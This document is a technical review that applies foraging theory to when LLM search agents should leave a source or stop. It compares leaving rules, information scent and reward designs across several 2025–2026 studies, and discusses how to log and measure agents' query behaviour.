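Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured diminishing returns in search agents in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*. They replaced the web with a simulated search engine and invented questions about future events, so that agents could not answer from memory. Each search could reveal at most one of the facts needed for the answer. For GPT-5 and an agent called MindWatcher, the average number of new facts per search dropped quickly over the first three searches and then fluctuated. MindWatcher found almost nothing new from the sixteenth search on. A third agent, MiniMax-m2.1, found fewer new facts per search at first, but its average did not drop sharply.

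These curves describe whole runs rather than single websites. The theorem treats R as a constant, but over a whole run it falls, because a single research question has a limited supply of fresh patches and the agent uses them up. Other tests of agents show a similar flattening. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), useful evidence often came early and a long series of low-yield searches followed. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) tested seven agents and found that recall levelled off after the first steps, which it attributes to limited exploration around the early evidence. If that explanation is right, much of the web was still unexplored when the agents' yields fell. An agent that estimated R from its own unproductive searches would then wrongly conclude that there was nothing better elsewhere.

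The models also treat patches as independent. Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil, in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, list the lack of an explicit spatial layout among the theorem's limitations. On the web, the independence assumption fails mainly because sites copy each other. If half of the facts on every later site repeat what the agent has already read, the rate available elsewhere falls from 1.59 to 0.80, and the best stay on the first site grows from 2.5 pages to 5.3. Overlap is therefore a legitimate reason to search fewer sites. But counting only new facts gives no credit for confirmation, and the homeowner may need a second, independent source for the rebate amount.

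The best time to leave a source can depend on what counts as a gain. In *PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026), agents collected web pages on a theme, with a budget of 10,000 page visits. Under one rule, an agent left a patch when the patch's average yield fell below the mean for earlier patches. When the theme was US universities, any page on a university's site counted as relevant. The agent visited 2,457 pages in a single patch around the University of Chicago's website. Of these, 2,399 were relevant, but they covered only 28 distinct domains. The 98% yield kept the agent in the patch, and by the end of the run it had reached only 2.4% of the 1,928 universities. If the gain had been the number of new universities, the yield would have dropped sharply much earlier.

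The value of distinct facts is not always additive, since some, like a programme's name and its eligibility rules, are useful only together. In the simulated-web experiment, MindWatcher found 35% of the necessary facts on average when it searched unaided, and answered 39% of the questions correctly. When the team gave it all the facts, it answered 85% correctly. An agent can have a high rate of gain over its first few searches and still fail to answer the question because it never found a fact the answer depends on.

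### The rare but decisive source

Maximizing the rate of gain is not always the right goal, even for an animal. Pyke notes that an animal that must survive a night without feeding may do better to minimize its risk of a shortfall. Stephens compares two options that both yield an average of 10 joules a minute, but with standard deviations of 10 and 1,000. A forager that maximizes its long-term average should be indifferent between them, but real animals are not. Yellow-eyed juncos preferred the steadier option when they had enough food and the more variable one when they were running short.

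A user of a research agent is often in a similar position, because one document can overturn the answer. Suppose one regulatory notice in 50 contains a correction that matters, such as the early closure of a rebate programme, and reading a notice takes 4 units of effort. The expected gain is 0.02 facts per notice, or 0.005 per unit of effort. The diet model would exclude these notices, since the average rate in the earlier example is 1.2. But if the correction would save the homeowner $500, each notice has an expected value of $10 and, at $0.20 per unit of effort, costs $0.80 to read.

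Measuring gain in dollars instead of facts corrects this mistake. But it requires an estimate of how often such notices contain a correction, and an agent that never opens one can't get that estimate or find out whether excluding them was wrong. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* extends the theorem to assign value to learning about the environment, apart from any immediate reward. A research agent could apply this by sampling a few sources from each excluded class, especially when the stake is high. This advice follows from the models and depends more on the cost of a wrong answer than on the rate of finding facts.

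### Leaving a patch and ending the search

The theorem determines when to move to the next patch, assuming another patch of about the usual quality is available. It does not determine when to stop searching altogether. In the example with T = 1, the agent leaves each site with more than half of its 12 facts unread, which is the right choice while fresh sites are available. Once they run out, the best option may be to return to the partly read sites, particularly if the user wants an exhaustive list.

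A deadline also changes the calculation. If an agent has six units of budget left and needs six to switch sources, it should stay where it is, however low the marginal yield, because it would have none left to search the new source. Pirolli and Card used a separate model for deadlines, which calculates the best next action from the time remaining and the state of the search. In their analysis of Scatter/Gather, the best strategy was to keep regrouping the clusters early on, when few of the documents in them were relevant, and to read through the titles later.

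By the previous section's test, an agent should end the search when another search isn't likely enough to change the user's decision to be worth running. This can happen while the long-run rate is still high. West and Dragut also asked for the 197 accredited law schools in the United States, which a single accreditation directory lists. Google's and Anthropic's research agents found 93% and 92% of the schools, while the best patch-switching rule found 87% after 10,000 page visits. An agent that has read the directory and checked that it is complete should stop there, even if the next patch is only one page away.

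## Choosing a leaving rule: past yield and information scent

Under the marginal value theorem, an agent should leave a patch when the patch's marginal yield falls to the long-run rate. A research agent on a new topic has to estimate both as it goes. It can base its estimates on what the current patch has yielded so far or on how promising the unopened links seem.

### Rules that use past finds

Biologists have proposed several simple leaving rules for animals that cannot know the average rate. *Fishing for the Right Words* (Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) matches five of these rules to the environments each suits.

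| Rule | When the forager leaves | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | After a set number of finds | Every patch holds the same number of items |
| Decremental | When its tendency to stay, which falls with time and with each find, reaches a threshold | Patches differ less than they would by chance |
| Fixed time | After a set time, whatever it has found | Items lie at random across patches (a Poisson distribution) |
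| Incremental | When its tendency to stay, which falls with time but rises with each find, reaches a threshold | Some patches hold far more than others |
| Giving-up time | After a set time without a find | Some patches hold far more than others |

Under both rules, the agent has a time allowance that runs down steadily, and it leaves when the allowance runs out. Each find adds some time under the incremental rule and resets the allowance to full under the giving-up rule.

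The rules differ because finding an item affects the forager's estimate of what remains in two opposite ways. One fewer item is left, but the patch may also be richer than the forager thought. Suppose websites hold 12 useful facts on average, and an agent has read enough of one site to have had a 50% chance of finding each fact there. The number of facts it should expect to remain depends on how much the number of useful facts varies between sites.

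| How sites vary | Remaining after 3 finds | Remaining after 9 finds |
|---|---|---|
| Every site holds exactly 12 | 9 | 3 |
| At random (Poisson) | 6 | 6 |
| Widely (geometric distribution) | 3.4 | 8.6 |

Nine finds mean that a site is nearly empty if all sites are alike, but that it is a rich one where the agent should stay if sites vary widely. When the number of items per site follows a Poisson distribution, these two effects cancel exactly, so the number of finds doesn't help the agent decide when to leave, and leaving after a fixed time works as well as any other rule.

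The web is probably closest to the last row. A search for heat-pump rebates returns a few sites with a dozen relevant facts and many with almost none, which favours the incremental and giving-up rules. A fixed-number rule suits narrower jobs, such as finding one rebate amount on each utility's website, where the agent should leave as soon as it has the amount.

A giving-up rule limits how many pages in a row an agent will read without finding a new fact, and that limit can be too short or too long. If each page on a site still has a 50% chance of holding a new fact, the next five pages will all be empty only 3% of the time, so an agent with a limit of five will rarely abandon such a site by accident. If the chance is 20%, this will happen 33% of the time. Leaving is then a mistake only if the agent could not do better elsewhere, so the limit should be shorter when better sites are easy to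 reach.

### How people decide when to leave

The review *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience* describes an experiment by Constantino and Daw (2015) in which people picked virtual apples. They repeatedly chose between harvesting the same tree, which yielded fewer apples each time, and moving to a fresh one. The richness of the environment affected when they left, as the theorem predicts.

Constantino and Daw also fitted two models of learning to these choices. In one, a person keeps a running estimate of the average reward rate and leaves when the next harvest looks likely to fall below it. In the other, temporal-difference learning, a person learns separate values for staying and leaving from the rewards that follow each. The first model fitted better, so people seem to learn the long-run rate as they forage, which is one way to apply the theorem without knowing the rate in advance.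 They still tended to stay at each tree too long.

Wilke and colleagues used words instead of apples. They showed 60 German speakers a series of nine-letter sequences and paid them €0.20 for each valid noun they made from the letters. Participants had to wait 25 seconds when they moved to a new sequence. Some saw only sequences of medium richness, while others saw a mixture of rich and poor ones. Sessions lasted up to an hour, and the researchers excluded the first 20 minutes from the analysis because people were still learning.

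The median stay was 138 seconds, and people typically left 38 seconds after finding their last word, which was too late. If everyone had stayed about 70% as long, they would have found words roughly 10% faster, and 50 of the 60 people would have done better. This loss is modest for such a large timing error, much as the calculated rate in the earlier website example changed slowly near its peak.

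The time since the last word, and the gap before that word, strongly influenced when people left. These cues suit a mixture of rich and poor patches, but people who saw only medium sequences relied on them just as much, although a different rule should have served them better. The same team had earlier found that people playing a computer fishing game used rules suited to very unequal ponds even when the ponds were alike. *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people do adapt, so the question is unsettled.

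*Structure learning as a mechanism of overharvesting* lists several explanations for staying too long: sunk costs, impatience, and the possibility that people value each extra reward less than the one before, which would make a poor harvest look better relative to a good one. It also objects that these explanations assume a forager who fully knows the environment. This objection applies strongly to research agents, because an agent that underestimates what other websites hold will stay too long on the current one, even if it has no human biases.

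### Information scent as a forecast

People in the word puzzle also responded to signs of future yield. Sequences of common letters allow more words (rank correlation 0.70), and people asked to guess quickly how many words they would find gave higher guesses for such sequences (0.65). Common letters were a kind of information scent, and they affected when people switched.

West and Dragut give scent a formal definition for web agents. For each unopened link u, let σ(u) be the estimated probability that the page behind it is relevant, given its address, the text around it and what the agent has found so far. The scent of the whole patch is the average over the h best links:

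γ = (σ(u₁) + σ(u₂) + … + σ(uₕ)) / h

If the estimates are accurate, γ is the expected number of relevant pages per page opened over the next h pages. The agent should leave when γ falls below the rate it expects elsewhere.

The choice of h affects when the agent leaves. Suppose the two best links score 0.9 and 0.8 and the next eight score 0.1 each. With h = 10, the scent is 0.25. If the agent expects 0.3 elsewhere, it will leave without opening either of the good links. With h = 2, the scent is 0.85, so the agent stays, opens both, and then leaves because the scent has dropped to 0.1. With a small h, the scent follows the marginal yield more closely, while a large h smooths out errors in individual scores.

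The definition measures relevance, which can differ greatly from value. A link to a sixth page on the utility's website is almost certain to be relevant but may add nothing new. Multiplying each probability by the number of new facts the page is likely to hold would turn γ into a forecast of marginal yield. Any forecast also depends on accurate cues, and the order of search results can distort it.

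Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, apply the idea in training instead. Their agent, InForage, does not score links. They treat its reasoning and its queries as the scent, on the grounds that a better query leads to more of the documents the answer needs. For a run of T steps (at least two), the reward is

R = β^(T − 2) × (A + αC)

where A is the score of the final answer and C is the largest share of the needed documents that the run had retrieved at any point. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, for example, a run that finds every document and answers correctly earns 1.22 if it takes four steps and 0.80 if it takes eight. A four-step run that finds every document but answers wrongly still earns 0.41, so the agent gets some credit for good searching.

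A small model trained this way gave exactly the right answer to 41.0% of questions on average across eight question sets, against 35.6% for the next best method. Scores fell when Qian and Liu removed the credit for retrieved documents. They also fell without the penalty for extra steps, except on a set of complex web questions that the team had built. Qian and Liu suggest that such questions need longer searches, so a uniform penalty on length may not suit them. The formula also requires a list of the needed documents, which training data can include but a user's new question lacks.

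### PatchScout: leaving rules on the live web

West and Dragut compared leaving rules directly on the web using PatchScout, a system they built to collect web pages on a theme. A patch consists of the top ten results of a query and every page within a few links of them. With eight links on each page, a patch three links deep would hold about 5,850 pages, more than half of the agent's budget of 10,000 page visits. The agent can't exhaust its patches, so its results depend heavily on when it leaves them.

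Three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.1, divide the work. The Scout writes queries that open new patches, taking into account how earlier queries turned out. The Forager scores the links in the current patch and opens the best ones. The Critic judges whether each page fits the theme.

The system switches patches when a signal falls below a baseline. The signal is either the patch's past yield (relevant pages divided by pages opened) or the scent of its ten best links. The baseline can be the mean yield of all earlier patches, or a moving average that gives recent patches more weight:

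new baseline = 0.7 × old baseline + 0.3 × yield of the patch just finished

Comparing each of the two signals, past yield and information scent, with each of two baselines gives four leaving rules. A fifth rule compares past yield with a fixed threshold chosen for each topic. West and Dragut also tested an agent that never switched and one that switched after every 50 pages (the fixed-time rule).

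They chose four topics with existing lists of members: 1,928 four-year US universities, the job pages of the Fortune 500 companies, 197 accredited law schools, and 133 colleges with autism support programmes. In the table, the first number in each cell is coverage (the percentage of listed members found), and the number in brackets is the harvest rate (the percentage of opened pages that were relevant). Bold marks the best coverage among the leaving rules.

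| Rule | Universities | Fortune 500 jobs | Law schools | Autism programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 1.7 (18.7) | 3.0 (0.8) | 1.0 (0.1) | 1.5 (0.1) |
| Every 50 pages | 16.1 (62.3) | 18.4 (15.3) | 72.6 (26.8) | 30.8 (4.1) |
| Past yield, fixed threshold | 14.8 (52.6) | 23.8 (22.5) | 85.3 (38.1) | **39.1** (6.1) |
| Past yield, mean | 2.4 (73.1) | 17.0 (30.1) | 72.6 (29.5) | 31.6 (4.9) |
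| Past yield, moving average | 4.4 (86.2) | 19.8 (23.2) | 70.6 (25.3) | 26.3 (3.7) |
| Scent, mean | **20.3** (77.7) | 20.6 (17.5) | 79.2 (33.2) | 33.1 (4.8) |
| Scent, moving average | 15.5 (68.3) | **24.6** (20.1) | **86.8** (37.2) | 35.3 (5.6) |

No rule had the best coverage on every topic. Scent did best on three topics, though with different baselines, and the fixed threshold did best on autism programmes. Ranking the rules by harvest rate would give a different order. On universities, the rule with the highest harvest rate (86.2%) found only 4.4% of the universities.

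The simple 50-page rule did surprisingly well. Only scent with the mean baseline beat its coverage on all four topics. Despite their extra calculation, the two rules that compared past yield with an average covered far less than the 50-page rule on universities and about the same elsewhere. The table reports only one run per rule and topic, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance. The harvest rates are also somewhat too high, because when West and Dragut had a sample of pages judged again on a finer scale, about a quarter of those marked relevant contained no evidence on the theme.

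West and Dragut set the fixed threshold for each topic after preliminary runs, an advantage that a user would not have. This came close to giving the agent the average rate that the theorem assumes it knows. With the other baselines, the agent had to learn the rate, and this went wrong on autism programmes because most patches yielded nothing. The baselines fell towards zero, so almost any patch looked good enough to stay in. With the moving average, five patches in a row with no yield reduce a baseline of 0.5 to 0.08.

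### Does the timing matter?

West and Dragut tested whether a rule helps merely by making the agent switch often. They made the agent that used scent with a moving average switch at random, with a 10% chance at each decision, which is about how often the real rules triggered a switch. Coverage fell from 86.8% to 25.4% on law schools, from 35.3% to 9.0% on autism programmes and from 24.6% to 2.2% on the Fortune 500. On universities it fell from 15.5% to 4.6%, although the harvest rate rose slightly.

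So the timing matters, but this does not prove that the agent needs to respond to what it finds. Like random switching, the 50-page rule ignores what the agent finds, yet it covered 72.6% of the law schools. Random switching produces many very short stays and a few very long ones, and that unevenness may account for much of the loss.

Good queries also mattered. When the Scout wrote all its queries at the start, before seeing any results, coverage of the Fortune 500 fell from 24.6% to 6.6%.

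### When a directory beats every rule

On law schools, Google's and Anthropic's commercial research agents beat every leaving rule because they used the accreditation directory. PatchScout also reached the directory, but a better leaving rule would not have helped it, because it put the roughly 200 links in a queue with all its other links instead of recognizing the list and copying it.

Without such a directory, the order reversed, with the best rule covering 20.3% of the universities and Google's agent 1.8%. Most of this gap reflects token use. Google's agent used about 0.7 million tokens and the best rule 7.3 million, but they found similar numbers of universities per million tokens (47 and 51). PatchScout sustained its rate over about ten times as many tokens.

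The commercial agents had no page limit and stopped when they had written a report. Telling an agent to continue may not be enough to change when it stops. West and Dragut tried several prompts on the open-source agent DeepResearcher, including one with a statement that stopping early was a failure. The agent always stopped before using all its allowed turns.

### Two faults in measuring yield

The rules based on past yield have two separate faults, and correcting one leaves the other in place.

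The first fault is to count relevant pages instead of new entities. This kept the agent around the University of Chicago's website for 2,457 pages, although its yield of new domains was only about 1%. Looking only at the latest pages would not have helped, because nearly all of those were relevant too.

The second fault is using the patch's average yield instead of the marginal yield the theorem requires. Suppose the first ten pages of a patch are all hits, the rest are all misses, and the agent leaves when the yield drops below 0.3. The average since the start is 10/33, or 0.303, at page 33 and 10/34, or 0.294, at page 34, so the agent leaves after 24 useless pages. If it averages only the last five pages, the yield is 2/5, or 0.4, at page 13 and 1/5, or 0.2, at page 14, so it leaves after four useless pages.

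The more early hits a patch yields, the longer the delay. After 100 straight hits, an agent using the running average stays until page 334, while one using only the last five pages would leave at page 104. Counting new entities doesn't prevent this delay. If the first ten hits were ten different universities, an agent using the running average would still stay until page 34.

Counting new entities or facts over only the most recent pages fixes both faults. The number of pages to count is a compromise between leaving a good patch too early and staying too long in a poor one. If half the pages in a patch are still hits, a given run of five pages has a 19% chance of containing at most one hit, which would make the agent leave a good patch. With ten pages and the same proportional threshold (at most two hits), the chance falls to about 5%, but the agent in the example leaves at page 18 instead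 of page 14.

Scent avoids the second fault because it concerns only pages the agent has not yet opened. It avoids the first only if the scores reflect what a page would add.

### Reading on or starting a new list

The results of one query also form a patch. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) describes a search as a series of choices between two actions. The agent can "select", reading the next document on a list it already has, or "spawn" a new list, for example by writing another query, and read the first document there. A leaving rule is then a policy for choosing between the two.

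Huo and colleagues compared four policies on a test collection in which human assessors had already marked the relevant documents:

- **Single list:** the agent reads down the results of one query.
- **Forward only:** it leaves a list after finding five irrelevant documents, writes a new query, and does not go back.
- **Bounded:** it does the same until it has used up its quota of new queries, then returns to what is left of the earlier lists.
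- **Move to front:** it starts with results from a batch of different queries. It keeps reading a list while the documents are relevant, and tries the next list after a miss.

In one comparison, each run ended after 20, 30 or 50 irrelevant documents in a row. Move to front found the largest share of the relevant documents at every limit and with all four retrieval methods. It also read the most, because a relevant document on any list reset the count. The forward-only and bounded policies found and read less than move to front but more than the single list, which found the least for the amount it read. The retrieval method mattered as much as the policy, so a user who wants a more complete search might gain as much from a better search tool as from a better leaving rule.

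Leaving a list after a single miss was reasonable in this experiment because the other lists were already at hand and switching took almost no effort. Under the marginal value theorem, very short stays are best in that case. The agent could also come back later, so it lost little by leaving too early. The same rule would be hasty on a website that took several searches to find.

This result seems to conflict with PatchScout's, where writing every query in advance greatly reduced coverage, but the tasks probably explain the difference. Huo and colleagues' agents looked for documents on one question in a fixed collection, and wrote the batch of queries after seeing the top results for the original one. A few rewordings may be enough for that. An agent that has to find 500 companies on the open web needs far more queries and can learn much more from the ones that fail.

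### Stopping or continuing by measured usefulness

The threshold on finds can also become a threshold on usefulness. The training system in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, which tells an agent to stop after several searches of low usefulness and can make it continue when recent ones were useful, scores each search as

U = ρN + (1 − ρ)E

N, novelty, measures how little the retrieved passages resemble earlier ones. E, effectiveness, measures how much the new evidence raises the model's probability for the correct answer. The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. Stopping after several low scores is a giving-up rule applied to the whole search instead of one patch.

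After training, the agent works without the controller. Compared with a version that never had one, it ran fewer searches on single-fact questions (1.6 instead of 2.0) and more on questions that combine several facts (2.4 instead of 1.8). The team then tried stopping the agent one search earlier and one search later.

| Accuracy | Single-fact questions | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own stopping point | 53.3% | 40.2% |
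| One more search | 51.8% | 38.1% |
| Without the last search | 40.1% | 29.4% |

Stopping one search early did five to nine times as much harm as making one extra search, which did only slight harm. If the same holds for longer runs, a leaving rule should risk an extra search rather than stop too early. But these agents made only about two searches per question, using a small model and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the result is weak evidence about a run with 80 queries.

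Novelty dropped quickly after the first search, but later searches still made the correct answer more likely. An agent that used only novelty to decide when to stop would have stopped too soon.

### Setting a rule for one run

A user with a new topic has no preliminary runs for setting a threshold, and the tests do not identify one rule to copy. They do support a reasonable combination, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

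For the heat-pump programmes, the agent would first run one or two searches for an existing directory. If there is none, it would count new programmes and new facts about them, and consider leaving a site after three pages without either. Before leaving, it would check the best unopened link. Suppose the utility's website yields seven facts on two pages and nothing on the next three, but one link reads "Income-qualified households". The agent should open that link because it points to something new. If the best remaining link is another page of installation tips, the agent should leave the site.

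The agent should also keep a list of the sites it left early, so it can return to them once new queries stop turning up new sites. If the agent adjusts its threshold to the yield of recent patches, the threshold needs a floor, such as one new fact in ten pages. Without a floor, a run of bad queries would lower the threshold and make the agent more likely to stay in bad patches when it should try a better query.

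## Recording the search and measuring how its queries move

A user needs a record of the run to check whether the agent followed its leaving rule, and whether its queries reached new parts of the topic or kept returning the same pages. This data is easy to save while the agent works and often impossible to recover later.

### What to log

*A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder et al., 2026) divides the trace into frames, each holding one query, the ranked results, and any reasoning the agent wrote at that step. The software saves each frame as the agent produces it, so a run that crashes still leaves a trace. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) also records the exact text the model saw, its token use and delays, and every attempt to open a page, including failures. A usable log for a research agent would contain the following:

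| What to record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Text and time of each query, and which sub-agent sent it | Repetition, changes of direction and drift |
| Every result, with its rank, address, title and snippet | What the agent passed over |
| Each page the agent tried to open, whether it loaded, and how much text came back | What the agent could have read |
| Pages cited | What the agent used |
| Time, tokens and money spent on each step | Switching cost |
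| Search engine, number of results requested, region, language and filters | Limits that the tools imposed |
| Errors, and the reason the run stopped | Whether the agent chose to stop |

The log should record how much text the agent saw, because an agent can open a document and see very little of it. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), a search inside a paper returned at most three passages of up to 1,800 characters each. The log should also include the actual queries as well as the agent's instructions. In one of that study's conditions, the prompt told the agent to use the full question word for word in every search, but the software did not enforce this.

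Technical errors can be mistaken for an agent's search behaviour. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch seemed to repeat its previous query on 4.8% of moves. Many of these were searches that the software had rejected because of their format, and excluding them lowered the figure to 1.5%. The same agent ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because its context was full. If a log recorded only the last query, the agent would appear to have chosen to stop in these runs.

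The log needs separate entries for the agent's stated reason for stopping and the technical reason. An agent might write that it has covered every part of the heat-pump question when the software stopped it at the twentieth query.

### When the agent reveals only its report

Providers differ in how much of the search they reveal. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), OpenAI's and Google's APIs returned both the queries and the source URLs, while Anthropic's returned only the URLs. Huang and colleagues had no internal search counts for OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, so they could score only its reports.

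Providers may keep more search data than they display. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected data that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had donated under European data-protection rules. The data included queries, results and cited pages. A European user may be able to request the same records.

A user who has only the report can still count the cited pages and websites, check their dates, run the same question several times to see whether the citations change, and compare the citations with an ordinary search engine's results. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) made this comparison for six AI search engines and found that 37% of the domains in their results did not appear in Google's or Bing's. This figure does not show which sources are better.

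In the donated data, DeepSeek cited 34% of the pages its searches returned, ChatGPT 13% and Grok under 2%. At those rates, ten citations could come from about 30 results or from more than 500. Citations also understate what the agent used. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite.

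### Four measures of movement

Suppose a run sends the queries q₁, q₂, …, qₙ. An embedding model turns each query qₜ into a vector of numbers, vₜ, so that queries with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the queries are unrelated. Let Dₜ be the set of pages that query t returned, Eₜ the set of words in everything retrieved up to that point, and Nₜ₊₁ the set of words in the next query that were not in query t. Both word sets exclude common words such as "the".

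- Similarity of successive queries = cos(vₜ, vₜ₊₁)
- Drift from first to last query = 1 − cos(v₁, vₙ)
- Result overlap = |Dₜ ∩ Dₜ₊₁| / |Dₜ ∪ Dₜ₊₁|
- Term adoption = |Nₜ₊₁ ∩ Eₜ| / |Nₜ₊₁|

Result overlap is a Jaccard index, the number of pages that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct pages across the two. Two successive queries about the heat pump might return these lists.

| Rank | "Sacramento heat pump rebate" | "Sacramento heat pump rebate income limit" |
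|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utility's rebate page | State programme |
| 2 | Installer's blog | Utility's rebate page |
| 3 | State programme | County housing office |
| 4 | Newspaper article | Installer's blog |
| 5 | Manufacturer's page | Legal-aid guide |

The two lists share three of their seven distinct pages, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The measure ignores rank and depends on how many results the agent requests. If the agent repeated the first query but requested ten results instead of five, the overlap would be only 5/10.

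The second query adds two words, "income" and "limit". If only "income" appeared in the text that the first search returned, term adoption is 1/2.

Similarity scores between queries need a baseline for interpretation. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs by Tongyi DeepResearch and found an average similarity of 0.66 between successive queries, 0.58 between non-successive queries in the same run, and 0.24 between queries from different runs. The scale varies between embedding models, so comparing runs scored by the same model is safer than relying on a fixed cut-off.

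Drift compares only two queries, so it is zero for an agent that explores five topics and then repeats its first query. High drift can mean that the search is progressing or that it is heading in the wrong direction. In one case that Kim and colleagues traced, the search tool's top 30 results contained three of the four papers the agents needed, but the agents' follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed them. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* removed details from users' questions and found that agents' queries then drifted further and returned more new documents, but the answers served the original question less well. The queries also took fewer words from the user and more from the model's own knowledge, so some of the extra breadth probably came from guessing what the user meant.

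Measures that compare successive queries also miss cycles. An agent that alternates between two unrelated queries has low similarity and low overlap at every step, yet finds nothing new after the second. The small open-source agents that Pezzuti and colleagues studied often behaved similarly, alternating between substantially new queries and exact copies of earlier ones. One of their runs lasted 186 steps. Counting the pages that no earlier query in the run had returned helps detect such cycles. In *ITER*, the number of new pages fell from 10 out of 10 on the first search to 7.6 on the second and 6.6 on the third, and averaged 3.9 from the eighth search on.

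### How agents moved in 14 million requests

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open-source search interface for research, between June and December 2025. The requests came from 558 anonymized addresses in 25 countries. The log did not store search results, but the team could recover them by resending the queries, because DeepResearchGym searches fixed snapshots of the English-language web. The log also does not record which model sent a query, what instructions it had, or how it used the results.

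The log also did not mark where one task ended and the next began. Studies of human searchers often count a new session after 30 minutes without a query, but agents can send queries in fast, parallel bursts. The team therefore took about 200,000 pairs of queries that were close in time and came from the same address. They used a language model, GPT-5 nano, to label whether each pair belonged to the same research task, and trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier matched the model's labels on 94% of the pairs held back for testing.

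The team then added each query to the open session it fitted best, or started a new session if the fit was poor or more than ten minutes had passed. This produced 3.97 million sessions. Nearly half contained a single query, and about 90% of the rest had ten or fewer. The team read 100 sessions, set aside four unusually long ones, and found that each of the other 96 had a single objective.

GPT-5 nano also labelled the purpose of each session and the move from each query to the next. A second model agreed with the labels for 95% of 2,000 sampled moves. This shows that the labels are consistent, but not that people would choose the same ones. The figures below cover about 339,000 moves in a random sample of sessions with two to ten queries.

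| Move | Example from the log | Share of moves | Query similarity | Result overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | "Recent climate data Durban" → "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 21.8% | 0.78 | 22.6% |
| Broadening | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" → "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9.0% | 0.80 | 23.5% |
| Pivoting | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" → "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37.1% | 0.55 | 7.4% |
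| Repeating | "Handi-Snacks parent company" → "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32.2% | 0.97 | 78.2% |

With ten results per query, an overlap of 78% means that the two lists share about nine pages, and an overlap of 7% means one or two. A repeated query therefore returns roughly one new page. Narrowing or broadening a query keeps about four of the ten pages.

Broadening was the rarest move in every kind of session, and it was followed by narrowing nearly half of the time. In one session, an agent narrowed from Napoleon's campaigns to Italy in 1796, went back to a broader query, and then narrowed again to the Egyptian expedition. Ning and colleagues interpret this pattern as a bias towards drilling down, in which agents make small edits when they should replan. The pattern isn't enough to establish such a bias, because many agents may have started with a query that was already broad enough.

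Fact-seeking sessions made up 89% of the labelled sample. Repeats accounted for 34% of their moves overall and about 43% by the ninth step. In sessions that required reasoning, only 18% of moves were repeats and 48% were pivots. The rise in repeats during fact-seeking sessions fits the idea that agents get stuck in loops of near-identical queries. But easy sessions end early, so the sessions that reach a ninth step are mostly those whose earlier searches failed. This change in the mix of sessions could produce some of the rise without any agent repeating itself more as it went on.

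The agents rarely changed how many results they requested within a session. DeepResearchGym allows up to 100 per query, but about 92% of sessions used 1, 5 or 10, and only 1.35% varied the number between queries. Fact-seeking sessions requested the fewest, 7.7 on average, compared with 25 for reasoning questions and 37 for how-to questions. Requesting so few results may cause repetition, because an agent that finds nothing useful in the first five can reword the query without ever seeing the results ranked below them.

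On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in text the session had already retrieved. The share was 78% for narrowing, 70% for pivots and 21% for repeats. The figure for repeats is low partly because the team scored a move as zero when the query had no new words. Chance matches may inflate the other figures, since long web pages contain many ordinary words. A match also doesn't prove that the agent took the word from the page.

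### A description, not a norm

These figures describe the agents that used one research interface in 2025. Less than 0.4% of a large sample of the queries resembled questions from four common benchmarks, so the log is not mainly a record of those tests. But 2.49 million of the requests came in a single week, and a few busy projects could have strongly affected the averages. The log also contains no final answers, so it can't show which moves helped.

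Newer agents look quite different. The six in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* repeated a query on 0% to 5% of moves and pivoted on 44% to 70%. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because that study counted a repeat only if the two queries shared at least 85% of their words, and a pivot if they shared less than 25%. The two Handi-Snacks queries in the table share one word out of five, so the move would count as a pivot under a word-based rule.

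The same study had human judgments of which documents were relevant, so it could compare moves with results. GLM 5.1 answered 74% of the questions correctly and gpt-oss-120b 38%, although both pivoted on about 47% of moves. Kimi K2.6 pivoted on 70% and answered 69% correctly, but on one question it made 54 pivots in 90 searches and never found the author it was looking for. Agents that repeated themselves more tended to be less accurate. This is weak evidence because there were only six agents, and they may have repeated themselves because they couldn't find the answer.

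Another run by the same agent, with the same tools, on a similar question is therefore a better standard of comparison than a target of 37% pivots or 9% broadening. A high repeat rate is a reason to read that part of the trace.

### What the tools exclude

The search engine can narrow a run before the agent makes any choice. Its index limits which pages it can find, its ranking determines which come first, and its settings limit how many it returns. In Kim and colleagues' study, the search tool's top 100 results contained 70% of the papers that had helped researchers, and the agents found almost none of the other 30%. An agent that bypassed the tool and wrote its own search commands did worse, keeping only 8% of the helpful papers that the tool had placed in its top 100.

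Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's searches returned about 14 pages per query, Claude's and Grok's about 9, and DeepSeek's between 5 and 6. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. Users asked different questions on each platform, which could explain some of the differences, but probably not why Claude's results included neither site.

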